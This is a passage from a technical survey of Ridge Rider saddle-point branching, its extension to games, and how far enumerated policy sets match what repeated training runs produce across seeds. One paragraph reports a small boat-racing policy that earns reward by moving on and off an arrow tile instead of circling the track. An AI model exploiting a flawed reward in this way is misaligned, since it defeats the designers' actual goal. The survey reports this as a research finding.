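The first move in the maze shows why this term is useful. Suppose that "up" and "down" each earn 1, "left" and "right" earn 0, and the policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(θ), where θ is its preference for that action. When all four actions are equally likely, the gradient isn't zero, because making both useful actions more likely raises the return. But swapping "up" and "down" doesn't change the return, so the gradient has no component along the direction that raises the preference for "up" and lowers the preference for "down" by the same amount. The loss has curvature −1/8 in that direction, because favoring either route makes "left" and "right" less likely. Following the direction one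 way leads to the upper route, and the other way to the lower route.

If the method minimized only the gradient, it could instead approach the coin-flipper, which never wastes a move. That policy is also invariant, but the loss has zero curvature there in the direction between the two routes because they are equally good, so Ridge Rider could not separate them.

In *Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games*, Lorraine, Vicol and colleagues (2021) describe choosing among several stationary points as still an open problem and suggest ranking the points by the total size of their negative curvatures. In the example, the origin scores 4 + 2 = 6 and each of the four saddles scores 1.8, so this ranking selects the origin, the starting point that leads to all four minima.

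### Interchangeable parameters

Symmetries can also reduce the number of ridges to explore. Suppose the parameters include N separate sets of m parameters each, and the loss stays the same however the sets trade places. Suppose also that the current point stays the same, which means that all N sets currently hold identical values. If the model has n parameters and N is greater than 2, the Hessian at that point has at most

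n − m(N − 2)

distinct eigenvalues.

In the simplest case, a player chooses among ten levers that all give the same reward, with one preference per lever. Here n = 10, m = 1 and N = 10, so there are at most two distinct eigenvalues. Swapping levers must leave the Hessian unchanged, so its diagonal entries all equal some number a and its other entries all equal some number b. One eigenvector raises all ten preferences together and has eigenvalue a + 9b. The other nine raise some preferences and lower others, and all have eigenvalue a − b.

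The saving is much larger in a network with 10 inputs, one layer of 64 hidden units and one output, without bias terms. Each hidden unit has ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, so m = 11, N = 64 and n = 704. The bound is 704 − 11 · 62 = 22, but it holds exactly only if all hidden units have the same weights. If the weights start with small random values, the eigenvalues form tight groups instead of coinciding.

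In the proof, swapping the sets turns an eigenvector into an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. If an eigenvector's entries differ between sets, swapping gives at least N − 1 independent eigenvectors with that eigenvalue. Swapping doesn't change an eigenvector that has the same entries for every set, but at most n − m(N − 1) independent eigenvectors can be of this kind. The network therefore has at most 11 eigenvalues from eigenvectors of this kind, and at most 11 from eigenvectors that differ between sets. Each eigenvalue in the latter group is repeated at least 63 times.

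Parker-Holder and colleagues conclude that in some settings the search can follow just one eigenvector from each group that shares an eigenvalue. In the lever game, favoring lever 3 and favoring lever 8 lead to versions of the same strategy, so the search needs to explore only one of them. This doesn't work in every setting, because two directions can have the same eigenvalue without being versions of each other. For example, favoring one lever and favoring a group of five are both eigenvectors with the eigenvalue a − b, but no rearrangement of the levers turns one into the other.

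### When a ride is sure to reduce the loss

Following an eigenvector doesn't automatically reduce the loss, because only the gradient is sure to point uphill. Parker-Holder and colleagues prove that the loss falls under three main conditions. The direction e must be well aligned with the gradient, its eigenvalue must be well separated from the next ones above and below, and the steps must be small. In symbols, suppose that

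⟨∇L, e⟩ ≥ γ‖∇L‖ and α ≤ gγ² / (16β),

where γ is between 0 and 1, g is the smaller of the two gaps between eigenvalues, and β limits how fast the Hessian changes from point to point. Two steps then reduce the loss by at least γα‖∇L‖. The proof also relies on the curvature being negative. The theorem's wording in the main text says that β limits the size of the Hessian, but the proof uses its rate of change.

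When the gap between eigenvalues is small, their eigenvectors turn quickly, so the direction after a step may be very different from the direction before it.

A ride can succeed without meeting the theorem's conditions. On the first ridge of the example, the two curvatures are both −1 at x = 0.5, so the gap is 0 and the theorem covers no step there. At x = 0.4 the gap is 0.72. With β = 12, which holds along the axis up to x = 0.5, the theorem covers steps of at most 0.004. The ride in the table used steps of 0.2, and the loss fell at every step.

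The theorem requires the gradient to align only with the eigenvector that the search is following, at the point it has reached. A NeurIPS referee doubted the condition on the assumption that it covered all of a large model's millions of eigenvectors, which can't all align with the gradient. The condition is easy to meet near the saddle, because the gradient is zero at the saddle itself and after a few steps comes almost entirely from the movement along e. More precisely, the loss keeps falling if the steps are small, the curvature stays negative and the directions at different points of the ride all overlap positively. These conditions aren't guaranteed to hold farther from the saddle.

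The theorem also guarantees only that the loss falls, not that a ride reaches a minimum or that two rides end at different minima.

### Working without the full Hessian

The Hessian of a network with one million weights has a trillion entries, so the exact algorithm is limited to very small models. The approximate version never computes the whole matrix. It uses only Hessian-vector products,

Hv = ∇(∇L · v),

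which standard software computes efficiently by differentiating twice. In the example, v = (1, 0) selects the x-slope, 4x(x² + y² − 1). The gradient of that slope at the origin is (−4, 0), which is the first column of the Hessian.

Liu and colleagues approximate the same product from two gradients. The x-slope is −0.396 at (0.1, 0) and 0.396 at (−0.1, 0). Dividing the difference, −0.792, by the distance of 0.2 between the points gives −3.96, close to the exact −4.

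To find the most negative curvatures, the approximate version uses the power method (also called power iteration), which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by I − αH. At the origin, with α = 0.05, each multiplication scales the x component by 1.2 and the y component by 1.1. The same arithmetic pulls gradient descent toward the x-axis, but the power method can record the first eigenvector, remove it from the vector, and repeat the process to find the second. Lorraine and colleagues recommend using I − αH because its largest eigenvalues are often simpler to find than the most negative ones of the Hessian.

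After each step along the ridge, the exact algorithm would compute all eigenvectors again. The approximate version instead adjusts its current guesses for e and λ by gradient descent on

‖He / (λ‖e‖) − e / ‖e‖‖²,

which is 0 when He = λe. The previous eigenvector is usually a good first guess. A second theorem says that the overlap with the true eigenvector after t adjustments is at least

1 − (1 − g/4)ᵗ,

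where g is now the smallest of 1/4 and the two gaps. With g = 1/4, 50 adjustments guarantee an overlap of 0.96. With a gap of 0.01, the same guarantee takes about 1,290 adjustments. Close eigenvalues, which symmetries tend to produce, are thus expensive to keep apart.

The published pseudocode for the approximate version also doesn't explore a tree of branches. It picks a ridge at random from those with the most negative eigenvalues, follows it, picks another when that one ends, and eventually returns a single model. Enumerating solutions requires running it repeatedly with different choices.

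### Missed minima, duplicates and arbitrary directions

Even the exact algorithm can miss minima, because a minimum need not lie at the end of any ridge. For example, suppose a loss has a single weight x, its slope is x(x² − 1)(x² − 4)(x² − 9), and its value at x = 0 is 0.

| x | Loss | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | maximum |
| ±1 | −8.0 | minimum |
| ±2 | 6.7 | maximum |
| ±3 | −50.6 | minimum |

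The point x = 0 is stationary, has negative curvature and doesn't move when x changes sign, so it is a natural starting point. Ridge Rider goes right to x = 1 and left to x = −1. Both are minima, so the tree is complete, but the search has missed the two best minima. Ordinary gradient descent starting at x = 2.5 would find one of them.

Yin, Yu and Zhang (2020), in *Searching the solution landscape by generalized high-index saddle dynamics*, use a related method that can also climb, aiming to map all stationary points and the connections between them. To climb, the method reverses the force along chosen directions and keeps descending in the rest. In the one-weight example, it could climb from x = 1 to the maximum at x = 2 and then descend to x = 3. Ridge Rider has no such upward search. Climbing lets the search leave a region, but it doesn't prove that the search has found every region.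 Liu and colleagues call this the completeness problem and aim for a "nearly complete" map.

The tree can also contain the same minimum many times. For example, the loss (x² − 1)² + ½(y² − 1)² has minima at the four points (±1, ±1) and a maximum at the origin, with curvatures of −4 and −2. If the search follows x first, it reaches a saddle at (1, 0), branches again along y, and arrives at (1, 1) with the fingerprint [1, 1]. If it follows y first, it reaches a saddle at (0, 1), then branches along x to the same minimum with the fingerprint [2, 1].

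If the loss has ten weights and each has its own such term with a different coefficient, there are 1,024 minima. The search can settle the weights in any order, so each minimum has 10! = 3,628,800 fingerprints. We can therefore infer little about the number of solutions from the number of fingerprints. Another NeurIPS referee tested random cubic polynomials in two variables and found that the ridges sometimes moved apart and sometimes came together.

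Liu and colleagues call the task of recognizing duplicates the identification problem. Comparing coordinates solves it in this example, but not in a neural network, because reordering the hidden units changes the coordinates without changing the policy. For a neural network, the search therefore needs a rule for which policies count as the same, as the behavioral methods do.

Repeated eigenvalues cause a third problem. Randomly chosen symmetric matrices almost never have them, but symmetries in the loss make them common, and the maximally invariant saddle is chosen for its symmetry. Yin and colleagues illustrate their map with the loss (x² − 1)² + (y² − 1)². At its origin both curvatures are −4, so every direction is an eigenvector, and the pair the software returns is arbitrary. Rides along the two diagonals lead straight to the four minima, where the loss is 0, but rides along the two axes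 end at four saddles, where the loss is 1, and the search must branch again to reach the minima.

Both choices eventually find all four minima here, but the fingerprints have two entries under one choice and one under the other. The example also shows why one representative per group may not be enough. The symmetries of this loss can map one axis to the other, or one diagonal to the other, but never an axis to a diagonal. A search that stopped after its first rides would return four minima or none, depending on how the software broke the tie.

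In neural networks, the saddle points where Ridge Rider branches may not be isolated. Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2024), in *Geometry of Critical Sets and Existence of Saddle Branches*, studied networks with one hidden layer and found that the stationary points that produce the same output form connected sets. For example, a hidden unit with an outgoing weight of 1 can be split into two identical units with outgoing weights δ and 1 − δ without changing the output. If the original network is at a stationary point, the gradient stays zero for every value of δ, so one stationary point of the smaller network becomes a line of stationary points in the larger one. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a set contains saddles whenever a narrower network could produce the same output. A search tree with one node per stationary point would then have infinitely many nodes, and Ridge Rider's list of ridges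 depends on which of these points it reaches.

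## What saddle branching found in experiments, and its extension to games

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested Ridge Rider on decision trees, a coordination game and two image-classification tasks. Only the trees come with a complete list of good solutions, which is needed to measure what share of them the search finds.

### Decision trees

The agent starts at the root of a tree and goes left or right at each node until it reaches a leaf, which gives a reward of either 10 or −1. For each node, the policy has one number that represents its preference for going left. A solution is a path to a leaf with a reward of 10.

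Suppose a tree has two levels and pays 10 for left-left and right-right. Ridge Rider starts from the policy that goes left or right with equal probability at every node. The loss there curves down along a single eigenvector, with a curvature of −0.97, which raises the preference for left at all three nodes. Following this eigenvector leads to left-left, and following it in reverse leads to right-right. Gradient descent from the same start learns the correct second turn on each side but still picks left or right with equal probability at the root, and repeating it gives the same policy. A random direction sets each preference randomly, so its chance of leading to any particular leaf halves with each extra level.

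The experiment used 20 random trees at each depth of 4, 6, 8 and 10. Ridge Rider searched breadth-first and kept at most six ridges per branching point. It often found over 90 percent of the rewarded leaves. With the same number of steps, gradient descent found at most 50 percent, whether it started at a random point or at the saddle. Following random directions from the saddle also did poorly.

Updating the eigenvectors mattered less than choosing them well at the start. On trees of depth 12, following the original eigenvectors without updating them did about as well as the full method. On the shallower trees, a version with fixed eigenvectors and a fixed step size did worse than the full method but beat every baseline. This may be because the original eigenvector already points to the right choice at every node, as it does in the two-level tree.

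These runs computed the loss exactly, using full knowledge of the tree. Parker-Holder and colleagues also estimated it from 100 sampled episodes at a time using DiCE, which gives correct higher derivatives from samples. Ridge Rider found clearly more solutions than a standard policy gradient method on trees of depth 4 and 6, and somewhat more on larger trees.

### The lever game

Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, both get its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Seven levers have a payoff of 1, two have a payoff of 0.8 and one has a payoff of 0.6.

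A player who trains with a copy of itself should settle on a lever that pays 1. But a separately trained partner may settle on any of the seven levers that pay 1, so the two match only one time in seven and average 0.14. If both instead aim for a lever that pays 0.8, they match half the time and average 0.4. If both choose the 0.6 lever, they always match and get 0.6, because they can identify it as the only one with its payoff. The 0.6 lever is therefore the best choice for zero-shot coordination, even though it pays the least.

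Ridge Rider finds this lever because of the curvature at the saddle. If both players use every lever there, all levers must have the same expected payoff, because otherwise a player could raise the return by favoring a better one. The lower a lever's reward, the more often the partner must choose it: 14.9 percent for the 0.6 lever, 11.2 percent for each 0.8 lever and 9.0 percent for each of the others. The loss curves down in nine directions in which both players shift their choices together.

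| Direction | Curvature | Number of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Favor the 0.6 lever over the rest | −0.0127 | 1 |
| Favor one 0.8 lever over the other | −0.0100 | 1 |
| Favor mainly the two 0.8 levers over those that pay 1 | −0.0095 | 1 |
| Favor some levers that pay 1 over others that pay 1 | −0.0080 | 6 |

The first ridge is the same in every run. Following it one way leads to the 0.6 lever, while following it the other way spreads the players evenly over levers with equal payoffs, which earns at most 0.4. Ridge Rider keeps the way with the higher return. The second ridge is also the same in every run, but its two ways lead to different 0.8 levers with the same return, so separate runs may end at different levers. The last six directions have the same curvature, so their order and exact composition are arbitrary.

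*Goodhart's law, diversity and a series of seemingly unrelated toy problems* (Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2020) reports that in its experiments the first ridge always led to the 0.6 lever. The next two were each equally likely to lead to either of the 0.8 levers, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

Separately trained players can use the fingerprint to identify the same solution. They agree in advance on a list of fingerprints to try. Each player runs the search several times, pairs up policies that share a fingerprint, and uses a policy whose fingerprint has the best average score. The best fingerprint scored 0.6, the most that players can guarantee without a shared convention. Unlike Other-Play, Ridge Rider doesn't require knowing in advance which levers are interchangeable.

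This suggests a check for enumeration. If a fingerprint leads to compatible policies in every run, the task itself distinguishes that solution from the others. If it doesn't, the search has probably made an arbitrary choice among equivalent solutions. But the order of the ridges is a poor guide to what ordinary training produces. The 0.6 lever comes first, while self-play training that starts with all levers equally likely moves toward the levers with a reward of 1.

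### Digits and colors

The approximate version of Ridge Rider trained a small neural network to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, with about 98 percent accuracy. Updating the eigenvector was essential for this task. With the original eigenvector, no run in a sweep of 2,000 random settings got past about 90 percent, which a linear classifier can match. Runs that followed random directions stayed below 30 percent, even when Parker-Holder and colleagues made sure each direction initially reduced the loss.

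The first ridge also determined which digits the network learned first. Ridges with the most negative curvature led to 0 and 1, intermediate ones to 2 and 3, and those ranked beyond about 30 to 8. The ridges therefore lead through different networks early in training, but a network that learns 8 first may eventually classify every image the same way as one that learns 0 first.

Colored MNIST is a better test because it has two distinct solutions. The network must tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong. Each image is red or green, and the color matches the label in 80 percent of one training set, 90 percent of another, and only 10 percent of the test set. A network that relies on color does well in training but scores badly on the test set, while a network that recognizes the digits perfectly scores 75 percent on both.

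| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.8% |
| Ridge Rider | 65.5% | 58.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 69.7% | 65.7% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Perfect use of the digit | 75% | 75% |

Invariant risk minimization is designed to find features that predict the label equally well in every training set. Ridge Rider did almost as well as this method and far better than ordinary training, so it must have relied mostly on the digits.

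But this was a modified version of Ridge Rider. The first part of the network learned features that gave both training sets a common eigenvector with similar negative curvature, and the method then followed that eigenvector through the rest of the network. It needed two training sets that differed in how reliable color was, and it searched for one shared solution instead of listing several. The reported accuracy is also the peak, reached nine steps along the ridge.

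### Do eigenvectors really produce diversity?

NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) praised the method's novelty but objected that the paper offered no mathematical insight into diversity, its key claim. It added that even without such analysis, a comparison with random descent directions at right angles to each other would have been informative.

The ablations partly make that comparison. On the trees, random directions found far fewer solutions, which is direct evidence that the eigenvectors help with diversity. But Parker-Holder and colleagues don't say whether the random directions were at right angles, and in a tree with only a few nodes, random directions can overlap a lot. The MNIST comparison measured accuracy, so it shows that eigenvectors are better for training one network, but not that they lead to different networks. The ablations also don't show when different eigenvectors should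 lead to different solutions. Ridges that leave the saddle at right angles can still end at the same minimum.

### Games: when training goes in circles

Ridge Rider assumes a single loss, but in a game each player changes its own parameters to reduce its own loss. Lorraine and colleagues extended the method to games and called it Generalized Ridge Rider.

Suppose one player controls x and has the loss xy, while the other controls y and has the loss −xy. Their gradients are y and −x. The game Hessian is the matrix of derivatives of these gradients:

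Ĥ = [0, 1; −1, 0],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. An ordinary Hessian is symmetric, but this matrix is not, and its eigenvalues are the imaginary numbers i and −i. With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent turns the point (x, y) by about 5.7 degrees around the origin and moves it 0.5 percent farther out. No direction stays the same, so there is no ridge to follow.

Generalized Ridge Rider therefore looks for bifurcations, Lorraine and colleagues' term for points where a small change in the parameters makes training end up somewhere else. With a single loss, the relevant bifurcations are saddle points. In games, they can also be far from any point with zero gradient. For instance, they may lie on a boundary where training settles down from starting points on one side and circles from those on the other.

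To find such points, the method measures how quickly nearby training runs separate. Let Jⱼ be the matrix that describes how step j of the optimizer changes a small displacement. For plain gradient descent with step size α, it is I − αĤ. The truncated Lyapunov exponent in a direction d of length 1 is the average of

log ‖Jⱼ d‖²

over the first k steps. It is positive if the steps mostly stretch a displacement along d, and negative if they mostly shrink it.

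For example, in the two-weight loss from the previous section with α = 0.05, displacements at the origin grow fastest along the x-axis, by a factor of 1.2 per step, so the largest exponent is log 1.44 = 0.36. At the minimum (1, 0), the factors along the two axes are 0.6 and 0.9, so even the largest exponent is −0.21. Maximizing the exponent therefore leads away from the minima, toward places where training runs separate.

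The full Lyapunov exponent averages over infinitely many steps, almost all of them near the point where training ends. Every start that leads to that point therefore has the same exponent, which leaves a search no gradient to follow. If the average covers only k steps and k is too small, the search may miss a boundary a few steps away. In the small test games, about ten steps worked well.

The search uses gradient ascent on the exponent to find a starting point, moves both ways along the directions of fastest separation, and then trains normally from each new point. For several directions, maximizing the smallest exponent works better than maximizing the sum, because one very large exponent can make the sum high even when trajectories converge in another direction.

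### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the iterated version, they play repeatedly, so a player can reward cooperation and punish defection. Each policy here is a set of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each combination of the players' moves in the previous round. Mutual cooperation has a loss of 1 and mutual defection a loss of 2.

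Lorraine and colleagues compared branching with random starts, and used 20 starts because ten parameters give at most 20 branches. They used plain gradients and LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a method in which each player considers how its choices will affect what the other learns.

| Search | Player 1's loss, lowest to highest | Chance of cooperating after mutual cooperation |
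|---|---|---|
| 20 random starts, plain gradients | 1.997–1.998 | 14–48% |
| 20 random starts, LOLA | 1.000–1.396 | 9–100% |
| Branching from a random start | 2.000–2.000 | 3% |
| Branching from a bifurcation, plain gradients | 1.000–2.000 | 3–99.9% |
| Branching from a bifurcation, LOLA | 1.000–2.000 | 6–99% |

With plain gradients, all 20 random starts ended in near-total defection, while with LOLA all ended closer to mutual cooperation than to mutual defection. Branching from a bifurcation found both outcomes with either optimizer, but branching from an ordinary random start led to defection every time.

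The fourth row matters most for enumeration. Plain gradients can reach cooperation, but only from starting points that were not in the random sample. Branching found the cooperative outcome but did not measure how often random starts would reach it.

### How far the method has scaled

The reinforcement learning experiments with Ridge Rider used policies with one number per node or lever, and the prisoner's dilemma experiment had ten parameters in total. The researchers could compute the loss and the Hessian exactly in most of these cases. The neural networks were small and were trained on image tasks.

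Lorraine and colleagues also tried generative adversarial networks (GANs), pairs of networks in which one generates data and the other is trained to distinguish them from real data. They used data from a simple mixture of Gaussians. Starting points with larger exponents led to better groups of five GANs, and the best group modeled the data better than any of its members. This suggests that the members had learned different parts of the data, but the experiment did not include a comparison with five GANs from ordinary random seeds. Lorraine (2023) writes in *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* that scaling to GANs remained difficult, especially when optimizing the exponent.

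Very little has followed in reinforcement learning, and no published work seems to apply saddle branching to a large policy network. The closest recent method, from *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026), starts from a trained network instead of a saddle and moves in directions where the loss is nearly flat. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the policy's actions as much as possible while keeping an estimate of its return constant. A few gradient steps then correct any drift, and the process repeats.

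One experiment used a policy that steered a simulated fly to the source of an odor. Under the original policy, the fly flew straight into the plume, while under the alternative it followed the plume's edge and earned a similar return. On a simulated four-legged robot, the method changed the timing of the legs without lowering the return. Random weight changes that altered the actions by the same amount reduced the return by more than half.

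In a third task, such a search exposed a flaw in the reward. A boat should circle a track, but the reward counts entries onto arrow tiles, so moving on and off one tile also earns reward. Huang and colleagues trained ten policies on actual progress, and all ten circled the track. They then searched for different policies while preserving the tile reward, and three of the ten searches produced a policy that used this exploit. A policy trained directly on the tile reward also learns the exploit, so ordinary training would have revealed the flaw in this case too.

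These policies were still small, with about 16,000 weights for the boat, but the method also worked on an image classifier with 22 million. One reason it scales better is that it can use any nearly flat direction, so it doesn't need to distinguish individual eigenvectors. However, it explores only the region connected to one trained network. Huang and colleagues note that it can't determine whether other, separate regions exist. Branching at a saddle is meant to reveal such regions.

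### Noise, interior eigenvalues and cost

Reinforcement learning normally estimates the loss from sampled episodes, and its estimates of second derivatives are especially noisy. Pacchiano and colleagues concede that the method may need a great many samples. In a tree of depth 10, for example, the uniform policy reaches any given bottom leaf on average once in 1,024 episodes, so 91 percent of batches of 100 episodes contain no visit to it. A Hessian estimated from one of those batches contains no information about that leaf's reward.

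Noise also disrupts the fingerprint. In the lever game, the second and third curvatures differ by only 0.0006. An error of that size can mix the two eigenvectors or swap their order, so that the same fingerprint refers to different solutions in different runs.

Parker-Holder and colleagues also call for better ways to compute eigenvectors far from the ends of the spectrum. The power method must find and remove 39 ridges before it can reach the fortieth, so errors accumulate in the later ridges, which matter most for enumeration.

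Lorraine also gives no guarantees for the extension to games when training is noisy or when the best parameters are infinitely large. Many reinforcement learning problems have both features. For instance, a policy that computes its action probabilities from exp(θ) can choose an action with certainty only if some preference θ is infinite.

Following even a single ridge takes a lot of computation. An MNIST classifier reached 91 percent accuracy after a million Hessian-vector products with Ridge Rider's method of estimating eigenvectors, and 93 percent with the estimator from Lorraine and colleagues. Ordinary gradient descent easily fits all the training images. A search tree multiplies the computation for one ridge by the number of branches.

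## Does an enumerated set match what training would produce?

Most search methods violate the premises needed to treat the policies they find as the set that training could produce. With these methods, we can't conclude that the training setup could have produced policy P because the search found it, or that training won't produce P because the search found nothing like it.

### From "found" to "reachable"

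Finding a policy P shows that the network can represent P and that P earns a certain return. For training to produce P, ordinary updates must also lead from a typical starting network to P, and later updates must not replace it before training stops.

Most searches find their policies through steps that ordinary training never takes. MAP-Elites makes random mutations and keeps a poor gait if it is the best of its kind, while training for return would move away from it. A diversity reward led a simulated dog to stand on three legs, though all the separately trained dogs stood on four. In the two-weight example, Ridge Rider's forced directions led to two minima that ordinary runs reach from only about 0.7 percent of nearby starting points.

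Training can fail to reach a policy even when that policy is optimal. *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes a toy task in which two actions, −0.5 and 0.5, earn the same maximum reward. The 960 demonstrations used for the initial training, across five seeds, covered only one of these actions. Fine-tuning with DPPO, a policy gradient method, never moved the policy beyond the demonstrated action, and another baseline only spread its actions more widely around it. A method that deliberately samples rare actions and adds the good ones to the training data did recover the other action. An enumeration built with that method could therefore include a policy that DPPO did not reach in these runs.

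An enumerated set is better evidence of what training would produce when the search resembles training more closely. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment by Lorraine and colleagues, the search chose only the starting points and then trained normally. Normal training can therefore reach every policy the search found, though perhaps only from starting points that the usual random initialization would never pick.

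### From "not found" to "unreachable"

A search can miss P for reasons unrelated to training. The descriptor may put P in the same cell as a slightly better policy, as when a search that sorts by episode length loses one of the two routes through the three-by-three maze. A population of three can't contain four strategies, and a search that maximizes mutual information usually can't learn more skills than there are states, however long training lasts. The evaluation budget may also be too small. In the ant maze, four standard quality-diversity methods scored 0 on tasks that a search inside a pretrained model solved with the same number of evaluations.

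Thresholds on return cause another kind of gap, because α may exclude policies that training often produces. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports the final return of each of 50 seeds on a simulated gene-therapy task. When the agent lacked one component of the state, runs of Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, split into a dense cluster at low returns and a broad spread at higher ones. In 16 of the 50 runs, the agent completed the required sequence of gene modifications at most 15 percent of the time. A search limited to near-optimal policies would leave out these failures.

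Repeating the search with another seed is a simple way to check for missing strategies. On the button-pressing task, DOMiNO often settled on one part of the robot arm per seed, so each search missed strategies that another one found. The overlap between two searches can also be used to estimate the total number of strategies, just as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples. If one search finds 8 strategies, another finds 10, and 4 appear in both, the estimated total is 8 × 10 / 4 = 20. This assumes that the searches are independent and that every strategy is equally easy to find. Two searches with the same descriptor have the same blind spots, so the true number is probably higher.

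### How many runs it takes

The most direct way to learn what training produces is to repeat it. If a fraction p of runs ends in some strategy, n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1 percent, 100 runs miss it 37 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1,

which means 299 runs.

By the same formula, if none of n runs ends in a given strategy, the probability of that strategy could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, at 95 percent confidence.

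| Runs | Chance of seeing a 1% strategy | Highest probability of a strategy that no run showed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 63% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 20 | 18% | 14% |
| 60 | 45% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 299 | 95% | 1% |

All 20 ordinary restarts in Monster-Hunt ended in apple collecting, which shows only that the other strategies together probably account for less than 14 percent of runs. The same limit applies to the 20 random starts with plain gradients in the prisoner's dilemma.

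Enumeration can find a rare policy in fewer runs than repeated training. Suppose 99 percent of runs in the maze take the upper route and 1 percent take the lower. Repeated training needs 100 runs on average to find the lower route. RSPO should find it in its second run, because the second policy must differ from the first. With enough computation for 299 runs, RSPO could try many more novelty requirements, but in this maze it would soon return only clumsy variants of the two routes.

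The list still doesn't show how often ordinary training produces each route. If 3 of 299 ordinary runs take the lower route, its estimated probability is 1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent. RSPO would return the same two routes whether the split were 50–50 or 99.99–0.01. Enumeration therefore saves the most computation on rare strategies, but their presence on the list is also the worst guide to what training will do.

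Some methods assign probabilities to alternatives, but these need not match how often each alternative appears across training runs with different seeds. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes inverse probability scaling, which counteracts the tendency of common outcomes to receive larger updates. The policy then converges to probabilities proportional to the rewards. With three outcomes whose rewards are 1, 1 and 0.5, it would choose them 40, 40 and 20 percent of the time. Ordinary training that maximizes expected return would almost always end at one of the first two.

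### What independent runs produce

The best-known study of variation between seeds comes from supervised learning. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. Testing on such data therefore can't show which of these predictors the pipeline returned.

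They kept the model and the training data fixed, changed only arbitrary choices such as the seed, and compared the resulting predictors on stress tests, which probe behavior that ordinary test sets miss. Some break results down by subgroup, others change the distribution of inputs, and others alter a single input to see how the output changes. The main case studies covered computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. In each, predictors that were equally good on ordinary data differed on stress tests.

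This design samples the reachable set directly. D'Amour and colleagues studied whole pipelines instead of the loss landscape because practical tricks such as stopping training early are hard to capture in theory. Studying only the near-optimal set therefore wouldn't have answered their question.

Agreement between seeds isn't reassuring either. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network that diagnosed skin lesions partly by the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink helped predict the label in the training data, so training favors using it whatever the seed. Rerunning the training would show little variation, and every copy would have the same flaw.

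For reinforcement learning, Hussing and colleagues measured the differences between runs on 18 simulated control tasks with 10 seeds each. They define the behavioral consistency of a training algorithm as

V = E[D(πᵢ(· | s), πⱼ(· | s))],

where πᵢ and πⱼ are the policies from two independent runs and D is a divergence between their action probabilities. The average is over pairs of runs and over the states that the algorithm's policies typically visit. A lower V means more consistent runs. Two standard algorithms both earned high returns, but their runs diverged widely.

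Their remedy, Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED), adjusts how randomly the agent acts. The agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated return and T is a temperature. If the estimates in two runs differ by at most Δ, and both runs use T = Δ/κ, the KL divergence between their policies is at most 2κ.

Suppose that at the start of the maze one run estimates a return of 0.73 for "up" and 0.69 for "down", and another run has the two values reversed. We can ignore the other actions. At T = 0.01, the first run goes up 98 percent of the time and the second 2 percent, a divergence of 3.9. At T = 0.08, the shares are 62 and 38 percent, and the divergence is 0.12. A run has no access to another run's estimates, so QED trains two critics within each run and uses their disagreement to set the temperature. As the disagreement shrinks, the temperature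 falls and the policy chooses the higher-valued action more often.

QED reduced the divergence by a factor of about 100. Returns did not fall with a well-chosen setting, but the strictest setting lowered them by roughly 5 percent with one base algorithm and more than 10 percent with the other. The actions also became more alike, so the divergence didn't fall only because the policies became more random and overlapped more.

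The cheetah gives the clearest example of how this changes the reachable set. The three ordinary runs each started moving in a different way, and none began with the wide jump that all the QED policies used. The task was the same in both cases, so the near-optimal set was too. A search that uses only the task and the return would give the same list for both algorithms, and that list would be wrong for at least one of them.

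V can't be used to count strategies, though. Two nearly deterministic policies with the same gait can have a large divergence if their joint forces differ slightly, and an average over pairs can be the same for two tight clusters of runs as for a continuous spread.

### Seeds and starting points in language models

A language model has many strategies before reinforcement learning begins, so the starting checkpoint largely determines what training can amplify. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on known mixtures of data, then applied three reinforcement learning algorithms to mathematical problems. Training consistently converged toward one dominant kind of output from the pretraining data, but which kind depended on the model's size, even with the same mixture. A list of outcomes enumerated with a small model may therefore be wrong for a large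 one.

In an earlier controlled study, reinforcement learning settled on the single most accurate strategy from the pretraining data. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that it can instead produce a model that uses different strategies for different types of problems. A list of candidate models that each use only one strategy would miss this outcome.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolated the effect of the starting point by training different checkpoints of OLMo-2 on the same recorded answers with the same random rewards, which carried no information about which answers were right. Even so, across groups of 16 runs, the checkpoints had changed differently after 500 steps.

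Variation between seeds can also be larger than the effect under study. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with a reward for accuracy and three times with a reward for faithful reasoning, then scored how strongly its behavior depended on its reasoning. The accuracy runs scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The averages differ by 0.056, but the accuracy runs alone span 0.18 and include both positive and negative scores.

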